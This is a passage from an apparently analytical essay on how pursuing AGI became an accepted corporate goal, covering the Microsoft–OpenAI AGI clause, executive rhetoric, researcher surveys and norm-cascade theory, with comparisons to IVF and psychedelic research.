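None of the five seems to have suffered merely for declining to name AGI as its goal. Nvidia became the most valuable of the twelve without naming it. Companies were expected to produce results and could lose standing for weak AI products, though an ambitious research aim might have helped reassure investors.

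### How the AGI clause ended

The definition of AGI also had commercial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. A clause in their agreement ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI reached AGI. In principle the clause protected OpenAI's charitable mission, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to declare that it had reached AGI and Microsoft a reason to oppose the declaration.

By 2025 the clause had become a serious obstacle. According to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, was reportedly pushing to remove the clause, and had considered walking away from the deal. Goldman also cites a Wired report that OpenAI employees had debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later.

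In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added an independent panel, which took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI. According to the wording that Willison collected, Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The panel's decision could therefore have been worth billions of dollars, but the field had no accepted test for AGI.

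On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced a new arrangement to replace the existing one. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap.

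The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone, and Willison concluded the same from the promise that OpenAI's payments would not depend on its technical progress, though neither company said so outright. Each of the important rights now had a date or a cap attached.

The change makes commercial sense whatever the two companies believed about AGI, because a fixed date is easier to plan for than a scientific milestone whose meaning people dispute. It also let OpenAI's executives talk about having reached AGI without starting a fight over who owned the company's technology.

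### Why executives stopped saying "AGI"

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", but that summer he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley in The New York Times to stop fixating on superhuman AI, Goldman reported. Andrew Ng and David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, both called AGI overhyped.

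Goldman attributes much of the change to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August 2025. Many people had expected a breakthrough and got a modest improvement. Ben Goertzel, who had spent two decades promoting the idea of AGI, pointed out that the model still lacked real understanding and could not learn continuously. Investors could now compare each disappointing release with the promise of AGI made by a company raising money.

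Technology executives continued to back away from talk of AGI into 2026. Gizmodo quotes Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, calling AGI marketing "hypnosis". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term "outdated", and her brother Dario, its chief executive, said that he had always disliked it. Satya Nadella doubted that anyone would soon achieve AGI as Microsoft's contract defined it, and called companies' own claims to have achieved it "benchmark hacking".

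These people differed in what, if anything, they were giving up. Benioff's company had never aimed to build AGI, so he had no commitment to abandon. Dario Amodei preferred the phrase "powerful AI", but what he described was at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI. He thought it could arrive by 2027 and could transform health and prosperity or kill everyone. Nadella objected to the term AGI only months before his company set up a team to build superintelligence.

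OpenAI's aims did not shrink either. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5, Altman had described it as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said its purpose was to try to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as though the choice of term hardly mattered. The same month he set a target of March 2028 for a system that could do AI research by itself. That goal was more definite than AGI, which made it easier for outsiders to check, and it was arguably more dangerous.

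Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, suspected that the companies wanted to avoid regulation. He told Goldman that it was smarter for them to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors." He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. The accusation is plausible, but Zuckerberg and Suleyman both put "superintelligence" in the names of new teams, and an executive hoping to avoid regulators' attention would be unlikely to choose that word as a replacement for "AGI."

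Few executives gave up the aim of building AGI, lowered it or began to apologize for it, which suggests that the norm permitting companies to pursue it was not decaying. They seem to have stated the aim less often because it had become so familiar that they no longer needed to. Inside the laboratories, employees had begun to call themselves "AGI-pilled", slang for people who believed that AGI was coming soon or at least that models would keep improving, and they were arguing about how fast it would come.

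Internalization is only a partial explanation. People seldom argue about a norm they have fully internalized, yet Krishna, Benioff and Schmidt were all arguing in public. Executives also started using the term again when results improved, which suggests that they had avoided it partly because it was bad publicity. In the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI".

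### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, its largest training run so far, and designed it to work directly inside other software. In one demonstration, the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court, according to Fried's (2026) *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

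Brockman's claim was less definite than the headlines. He told reporters that people might eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and that he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". Brockman could have applied OpenAI's own definition of AGI, systems generally smarter than humans, but he treated the question as a matter of personal judgement.

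He explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI's founders had expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would recognize, but it had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing". He said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, said AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement, "so we don't need to worry about that angle anymore". A year earlier, such open speculation by OpenAI's president about whether the company had reached AGI would have concerned Microsoft's lawyers.

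Huang went further, and his position changed within days. On Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August, an analyst noted that OpenAI expected it could reach AGI by the end of the year and asked how that would affect chip demand. Huang replied that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI", but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" (NVIDIA, 2026). He said the important points were that AI was doing useful work at a profit and that more computing power would bring more profit.

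Eleven days later Huang replied to OpenAI's announcement with the post "AGI has arrived". In the full post, quoted in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), he mentions the Nvidia processors used to train Astra and another 400,000 coming online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that he had said much the same in March, when his example was the popularity of the AI agent OpenClaw. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make the claim wrong, but he made it in March, played it down in August and repeated it in September, so it isn't a useful measure of progress.

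The analyst's question may be better evidence of how attitudes had changed. In 2010, people rolled their eyes when Shane Legg brought up AGI at scientific conferences. By 2026, an analyst could ask about it on an earnings call as one factor in a sales forecast, without anyone having to explain the term.

The AGI Society, which runs the conferences that Goertzel helped to start, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society had done more than any other organization to make the term "AGI" respectable, and it was now asking for evidence before anyone used the term to describe a product. Its comparison includes Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, Nilsson's employment test, and modern benchmarks. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation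 game and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain.

Astra looks either superhuman or unreliable, depending on the benchmark. It solved 97.6 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, but its results depended on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that its score fell as low as 17.5 percent with the standard software, at one of the lower reasoning settings, but never below 96.7 percent with an adapter that preserved its earlier reasoning. Anyone asking whether Astra is generally intelligent therefore has to decide how much of the surrounding software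 to count as part of Astra.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted by the Australian Computer Society, said the puzzles measure how efficiently a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He doubted there would ever be a single test for artificial general intelligence, because of the word "general" in the name.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a more specific standard. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks, and regarded success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A test like this could still define AGI incorrectly, but both sides could agree in advance on what would count as passing.

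The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's own work from the combined work of OpenAI's systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalized and checked it. Even a perfect test of Astra would therefore have missed some of what OpenAI's systems could already do.

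## Norm cascade or response to evidence

Between 2023 and 2025, at least four companies in a group of twelve large technology companies that included Alphabet and Tencent began saying they were pursuing AGI. A norm cascade would explain this if companies had held back for fear of looking foolish and spoke up once others had made it safe to do so. New results would also explain it if they changed executives' minds about what machines could do.

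### The argument for a cascade

The argument that the goal spread through a norm cascade has four premises:

1. People and companies that said they were pursuing AGI faced a sanction.
2. More people favoured the goal, or thought it achievable, than said so in public.
3. The first companies to state the goal made it less costly for others to state it.
4. The companies that followed wanted to look legitimate, and were not just reacting to new facts about the technology.

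If openly pursuing AGI brought no sanction, there was no norm to overturn. A cascade could still have happened without hidden support, but it would have had to create new opinions instead of revealing ones people already held. If the followers cared only about the facts, they were responding to the same news and not to one another.

The first premise is more convincing for people than for companies. Legg and Goertzel remember ridicule, and Nilsson complained about colleagues who worried too much about respectability, but all three were talking about researchers, mostly before 2012. Ridicule at conferences was little threat to Alphabet. Microsoft put its name to a press release about OpenAI's AGI research in 2019, and nothing suggests that it lost customers or investors as a result. The most likely penalty for a company was trouble recruiting scientists who thought the goal silly. That penalty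 had gone by January 2024, when Zuckerberg said he was talking about general intelligence partly to attract researchers.

The dates are a problem for the third premise. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI made the term "AGI" legitimate among companies, investors and journalists in 2018, the year of its Charter. But none of the twelve companies followed for the next five years. Granovetter's model allows for this delay, because one person can start a riot when nobody else is quite ready to join. In that case, though, something other than OpenAI's example must have led the next company to act.

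The fourth premise is about motives, which are hard to observe. Zuckerberg gave investors a product reason for pursuing general intelligence and gave a reporter a recruiting reason, and both were probably sincere. The product reason is a response to facts about the technology, while the recruiting reason concerns Meta's standing in the profession it recruits from.

### What researchers believed in private

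The second premise is the easiest to test, because researchers have answered surveys about human-level AI for decades. The surveys' one large gap is that they did not single out the executives who decide what a company says about its aims.

Donald Michie, who ran the 1972 survey of computer scientists, also asked them about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 123 voters, 41 percent chose more than 50 years and another 41 percent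 chose "never".

If many researchers had been hiding their belief in AGI, they could have revealed it fairly safely by pressing a button, but few did. However, the question set a very high standard, since "every other aspect" of intelligence might include things a useful machine would not need.

In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would have associated the questionnaire with a particular group. Their choice is a sign that the term carried a stigma. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for something harder, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares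 the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Year with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 72 of 111 people at two AGI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 29 of the 100 most-cited living AI authors | The same | 2050 |
| 2016 | Authors at leading AI conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
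| 2022 | 738 authors at two leading conferences | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading venues, of whom 1,714 answered this question | The same | 2047 |

The 2012–13 results are the best evidence that researchers took AGI more seriously in private than in public. When asked about human-level AI without the term "AGI", the most-cited researchers in the field gave a date only ten years later than attendees of AGI conferences did. But 71 of the 100 did not reply, and those who thought the question foolish may have been the least likely to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the non-respondents held different views. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2050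 might also have seen no reason to work toward it in 2013.

The later surveys fit the second premise badly. Between 2016 and 2022, as language models improved from curiosities to GPT-3, the expected date moved by one year. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers therefore seem to have changed their minds at about the time companies began to declare the goal, which is what we would expect if both groups were responding to new evidence.

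Something besides technical evidence may have contributed to the fall. For 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The dates for near-term tasks had less room to move, but we would still expect a better understanding of the technology to change them first. Between the two surveys, AI had also become front-page news, and prominent researchers had signed two open letters about its dangers. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

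Private concern about extinction has a different history. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents gave an average probability of 18 percent that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad", explained in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 percent among AGI conference participants and 8 percent among the most-cited authors. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave such an outcome a probability of 10 percent or more.

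AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among the 1,321 who answered in 2023, the median was again 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The median had not moved in seven years, so the public alarm of 2023 seems to have revealed existing worry more than it created it. This pattern is closer to Kuran's preference falsification than anything in the forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

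The newer surveys show that most researchers did not adopt the companies' goal as their own. For its 2025 report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About 20 percent were students, according to AAAI (2025). TechSpot reports that 77 percent prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms existed. Most respondents evidently thought that others should be free to pursue AGI, a norm that permits the goal without prescribing it.

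In the same survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believe after the advances of the past year. By November 2026 some researchers had become warier of the companies' aim. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39 percent said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but neither result suggests that researchers as a profession had joined a corporate norm cascade.

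So the second premise is true of some founders, who wrote more boldly in emails than in announcements, and perhaps of senior researchers around 2012, but it is doubtful for the field as a whole.

### Four rival explanations

People who favour a technical explanation usually point to four results. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 followed in 2020 and 2023. A sensible executive might have dismissed AGI before these results and taken it seriously afterwards, without caring what anyone else thought.

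Two other explanations involve copying. In an information cascade, companies take their rivals' announcements as evidence that AGI is feasible. The other explanation comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble one another. Governments and powerful partners force organizations to conform. Organizations with ambiguous goals, or a technology they understand poorly, copy others that look successful. Professionals with similar training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. A company that copies successful-looking rivals may learn nothing about whether AGI is feasible, but following them protects its managers from blame.

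The remaining explanation is commercial. Promising AGI can bring a company money, customers and political support, whether or not it ever builds AGI.

| Explanation | What we should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rational updating | Announcements soon after major results, whatever rivals say; private forecasts that move at the same time; retreat when results disappoint |
| Information cascade | Late adopters that overrule their own specialists, but change course once they have better information |
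| Imitation under uncertainty | Similar names and structures, even at companies doing different work |
| Commercial use of expectations | Announcements aimed at investors and governments; vague definitions; missed dates that cost the forecaster little |

Meta is a good test of these explanations because LeCun and Pesenti, two of its own AI leaders, had dismissed AGI as remote or meaningless. A company with a strong laboratory should have had little need to learn from rivals' announcements, yet Zuckerberg adopted the goal anyway. His decision fits both kinds of copying, but a sensible chief executive might also have made it after seeing ChatGPT succeed while the company's own experts were sceptical.

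Imitation explains the form of the announcements better than evidence does. Amazon adopted the label "AGI" for work with a narrower aim. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team four months after Meta did. The Microsoft team's leader, Suleyman, fits DiMaggio and Powell's description of professionals who carry ideas between employers.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific or social merit. It also gives an example of a good idea that lost out, deep learning, which the field neglected for decades while industry invested in expert systems. That example weakens the paper's case a little, because luck and gatekeeping could equally have kept AGI out of favour before 2012.

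The other problem is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they share a goal. This affects how we count adopters. Meta, Alibaba and Amazon described quite different aims, so part of what spread between 2023 and 2025 was only the vocabulary.

### AGI as a story that companies tell

Several critics think the commercial explanation is the main one. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that promises to solve everything can justify almost any expense or harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who responded to concern about data centres' energy use by arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it. The institute adds that the promise of AGI protects the largest companies, because if AGI always seems close and depends on more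 computing power, investors have a reason to keep funding the companies that already have the most.

Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which is tied to a product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilization at some undefined time, so hardly anything that happens now can prove them wrong. Venture capitalists, who invest in risky young companies with a chance of enormous growth, encourage such promises. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank, the largest ever for a private technology company.

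Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compares belief in AGI with belief in a conspiracy, but concedes that they are not quite the same. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, believers postponed their predicted dates for AGI instead of doubting that it would come. Jeremy Cohen, whom Heaven interviewed, had studied a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When one of them died, the others concluded that the person must have been at fault.

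*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how the story works in two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's confident *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, and Dario Amodei's heavily qualified *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about 10,000. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each man rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in human history, admits some risks within an optimistic story, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without mentioning that they sell anything.

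Competitors have good reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that the resemblance comes largely from the position the two companies share. Barkett accepts that executives write such essays partly to support their companies' valuations and manage regulators, but argues that the essays also create the role of humanity's steward, which the executives then claim. Amodei worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, which weakens the inference, since two former colleagues may write alike because they learned to think about AGI in the same place. And since both companies set out to build very advanced AI, comparing them can't explain why Meta or Alibaba adopted the goal.

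These critics explain well why companies define AGI so loosely and talk about it so much to investors. They explain the timing less well, since companies wanted investors' money in 2019 too.

The charge that nothing can test belief in AGI is also out of date. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that benchmarks such as FrontierMath measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. The institute could reasonably reply that FrontierMath is still a narrow test, but this objection would be harder to make against the Navier–Stokes proof from a more capable OpenAI model, because nobody knew the answer in advance.

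People who expect AGI soon have also made forecasts that others can check. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a group with similarly aggressive expectations made a combined forecast for 2025 that was about right on benchmarks, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

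Some people outside the industry also expect fast progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, participants estimated when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for past accuracy rather than any connection with AI, said 2028.

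However, good results in 2026 don't show why companies announced the goal in 2023 or 2024, because a company could have copied its competitors and still made a choice that turned out well.

### Which came first

None of the twelve companies made an announcement in the two years after GPT-3, though some should have if results alone had driven the announcements. The first came from Alphabet in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT and about five weeks after GPT-4. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 worked better than people had expected, and that AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible".

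ChatGPT ran on a refined version of GPT-3, so its technical advance was less newsworthy than its popularity. Meta announced that it was pursuing AGI 14 months after ChatGPT's release, and Alibaba did so after 27 months. If companies had been responding only to published results, their announcements would probably have come closer together, although some may have waited until their own models were good enough. Alibaba's statement came a month after DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that also says it is pursuing AGI, released its reasoning model R1. A rival's successful product is both a technical result and an example to copy, so in such cases it is impossible to tell from the dates whether a company was responding to evidence or imitating its rival.

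The one-third tipping point from the study of international norms does not help much here. A third of the twelve companies is four, and Microsoft became the fourth clear adopter only in November 2025. No other company is known to have joined since. With the doubtful cases included, the total reached four in December 2024, rose by three over the next eleven months, then stopped. Women's suffrage, by contrast, spread much faster once a third of states had adopted it. Twelve companies are too few to rule out a tipping point, but the record shows no sign of one.

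A few critical companies mattered more than the total number that adopted AGI as a goal. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the first countries to give women the vote, New Zealand, Australia and Finland, were not great powers, and that the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. DeepMind and OpenAI were also small when they adopted the goal. But South Africa influenced other states on land mines through its moral standing, whereas OpenAI influenced Google by releasing a product that threatened Google's business. Such competitive pressure would have worked even on a company that cared nothing for norms.

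In a norm cascade, only early adopters should have to defend themselves. Here the pattern was closer to the reverse, since Pichai, the first, barely mentioned the goal, while Zuckerberg and Suleyman both took trouble to justify it. The kind of justification also changed. In 2019 OpenAI argued that AGI was worth taking seriously. By 2025 disbelief had faded but moral objections remained, and executives were mostly explaining why people could trust them with AGI.

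The five companies that never declared AGI as a goal do not seem to have suffered for it, so the new norm probably allowed companies to declare the goal but did not require them to.

### What fits each period

Before 2012, there were few results to respond to, and the handful of people who stated the goal did so from conviction. From 2012 to 2019, deep learning made AGI more believable, but the evidence also fits a small norm cascade among founders, investors and researchers who mostly knew one another. Those at OpenAI did not say publicly in 2015 what they said openly about two years later. All four premises are most plausible for this group.

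Between 2019 and 2022, no established company publicly adopted AGI as a goal, and researchers' forecasts hardly changed. Rational updating explains that pause better than a norm cascade does, if we assume that GPT-3 did not impress many people outside the laboratories. It also best explains why forecasts changed in 2023, the same year the first established company announced the goal, although executives were learning as much about the market as about the technology.

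In 2024 and 2025, companies' reasons for adopting the goal diverged. Imitation explains much of the naming at Amazon and the rush to form superintelligence teams. The commercial use of expectations explains why SoftBank, an investment company, adopted the goal. The timing of Microsoft's adoption reflects its contract with OpenAI. An information cascade is possible at Meta but hard to demonstrate anywhere, because no company is known to have dropped the goal after learning more. The results of 2026 gave companies better reasons to pursue a goal they had already adopted, but no other company is known to have adopted it because of those results.

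The earlier loss of stigma still affected the large companies, mainly in their choice of words. If AGI had been as embarrassing in 2023 as it was in 2003, Pichai would probably have merged Google's two laboratories anyway but described their purpose differently.

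## IVF, psychedelic medicine and solar geoengineering as comparisons

In vitro fertilization (IVF), psychedelic medicine and solar geoengineering, like AGI, once damaged the reputations of researchers who pursued them and later attracted large sums of money. IVF creates an embryo outside the body and transfers it to the womb. Psychedelic medicine uses drugs such as psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms", usually together with psychotherapy. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often by spraying particles into the stratosphere.

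These technologies became respectable in different ways. IVF's pioneers produced a healthy baby, and a regulator later decided what clinics and laboratories could do. Psychedelic researchers presented their drugs as treatments for specific illnesses and tested them in ordinary clinical trials. Geoengineering became a normal research subject after a Nobel laureate wrote in favour of studying it, although nobody had shown that it was safe.

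### IVF and the first healthy baby

In 1969 Robert Edwards, a physiologist at Cambridge, and Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, reported with a colleague that they had fertilized human eggs outside the body. With Jean Purdy, Edwards's research assistant, they were soon growing embryos for several days. They hoped to relieve infertility and eventually to help parents avoid passing on certain inherited disorders, according to *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*. In February 1971 they applied for long-term support from the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's main public funder of medical research, but the council refused.

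Martin Johnson, a former student of Edwards, later investigated the refusal with Sarah Franklin, Matthew Cottingham and Nick Hopwood. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that they spent three years on the council's records and other archives, read Edwards's private papers and interviewed many of those involved. They found that the council had at first been sympathetic and invited Edwards and Steptoe to work at its new clinical research centre. The two men preferred a grant at Cambridge, so they had to compete with other applicants. Referees doubted that Cambridge had suitable clinical facilities. They feared that babies would have fatal abnormalities and wanted experiments on other primates first. They also considered population growth more urgent than infertility and disliked the applicants' high profile in the press. The researchers summarized the reasons in BIOS News (2011) as "ethical caution,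 institutional politics and inexperienced grantsmanship".

Only part of this opposition was stigma. A referee who ranked infertility below contraception considered the work a low priority, and one who asked for primate experiments raised a safety objection that a supporter might also have made. The complaint about publicity is closer to stigma, and it resembles Andrew Ng's later complaint about entrepreneurs who hyped AGI. In *Nature* in 1971, Edwards replied that the argument about population was unjust to infertile couples.

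Many scientists also didn't believe the work was succeeding. According to the obituary *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)*, Edwards showed photographs of cultured embryos at a 1974 congress in Argentina, and an eminent Cambridge professor afterwards told a junior researcher that they weren't embryos because they were "all dead".

The history of AGI has no documented penalty like the MRC's decision. The biographical article *Robert Edwards* describes the decision's practical consequences as profound. For the next seven years the team relied on private money, and Edwards and Purdy kept travelling between Cambridge and Oldham. But one funder's disapproval could not stop them, because the Ford Foundation had endowed Edwards's post at Cambridge in 1968 and Steptoe had his own hospital practice.

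Louise Brown's healthy birth in Oldham on 25 July 1978 showed that IVF could work, in a way anyone could understand. Johnson and colleagues found that after just two healthy births, the MRC quickly began to support IVF research enthusiastically. But the Science Museum notes that the council again refused to fund Edwards, Steptoe and Purdy in 1981. Both accounts can be true, since a funder may come to favour a field and still reject its founders' application.

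Edwards, Steptoe and Purdy opened a private clinic, Bourn Hall, in 1980, and teams in Australia and the United States had announced their own IVF births by the end of 1981. By 2010, an estimated 4.3 million babies had been born through IVF and related treatments.

The moral dispute long outlasted doubts about whether IVF worked. It moved from the babies' health to the status of the embryos that doctors did not transfer. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In 1984 it recommended that a statutory authority license clinics and laboratories, and that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. In 1985, however, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to advance a bill that would have ended embryo research. The bill failed only because its opponents used up the available time. Parliament adopted Warnock's main proposals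 in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, twelve years after Louise Brown's birth.

Britain controlled IVF more formally once it was respectable. Clinics needed a licence and had to report their results, so the regulator could see which harms were common. The most common serious one was twins and triplets, which are riskier for mothers and babies, because doctors often transferred several embryos at once to improve the odds of a pregnancy. In the 1990s about a quarter of British IVF births were multiple. By 2019, after the regulator had pressed clinics to transfer one embryo at a time, about 6 percent were. The MRC's referees had been right to worry about the children's health, but they had worried about the wrong danger, and doctors discovered the risk from multiple births only by treating large numbers of patients. IVF became respectable in the United States too, but the country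 never created an equivalent licensing authority.

### Psychedelic drugs as ordinary medicine

Psychedelic research was respectable at first. In 1943 Albert Hofmann, a chemist at the Swiss company Sandoz, discovered the mental effects of LSD, and psychiatrists spent the next two decades testing it against alcoholism and other conditions. *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine* (Barber, Gardner and Carter, 2024) describes how LSD became associated in the 1960s with youth rebellion and opposition to the Vietnam War. Sandoz stopped producing it in 1965, the United States prohibited psychedelics in 1970, and the last American trial ended in 1976. After governments banned the drugs, universities and funders avoided the research to protect their reputations.

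Disappointing results probably contributed to the halt in psychedelic research, though researchers who want to revive the field often blame politics. Passie and van Elk (2026), in *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, reviewed 11 controlled studies from 1965 to 1977, most of them on alcoholism. American drug law had required proof of efficacy since 1962, and the researchers running these trials took the requirement seriously. In one trial, 135 patients received either 450 micrograms of LSD or, for comparison, 50. Most of the studies found no improvement that lasted beyond a few weeks. An earlier meta-analysis of a partly different set of trials found that LSD reduced alcohol misuse for some months, so the question is not settled. But if Passie and van Elk are right, the field might have shrunk even without prohibition, much as AI did when expert systems disappointed their buyers.

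The revival of psychedelic research began with studies of healthy people. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a study in which volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen received psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another. About two-thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* points out that the study's design probably contributed to this result. All the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally, and the researchers spent eight hours preparing each of them and told them that the session might increase their personal insight.

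The result was not entirely new. *Secular Mysticism* connects it with the Good Friday Experiment of 1962, in which a Harvard graduate student working under Timothy Leary gave 20 divinity students either psilocybin or a placebo during a church service. Leary later became the most notorious promoter of LSD. Griffiths was an established researcher on drug abuse at a leading medical school, and his study had an active comparison drug, careful screening and a cautious tone. Similar findings were easier to accept from such a source, so authority helped psychedelics too.

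Researchers then moved from studying mystical experience to studying illness, testing psilocybin on people distressed by terminal cancer and on people whose depression had not responded to other drugs. They were asking doctors to judge it like any other treatment for a particular condition, and a doctor could support that without approving of the counterculture or recreational use.

Popular writing also reduced the stigma. In 2021 Barber and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian psychedelic researchers, most of whom brought up Michael Pollan's book *How to Change Your Mind* (2018). One pharmacologist said that after the book and an earlier New Yorker article, many people "lost their fear of stigma and backlash" and began to speak up. This closely matches Sunstein's account of hidden opinions, although it is one person's recollection. Several interviewees described institutions blocking researchers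 from applying to do such work, but two thought psychedelics had been no harder to study than other subjects with scarce funding and strict rules.

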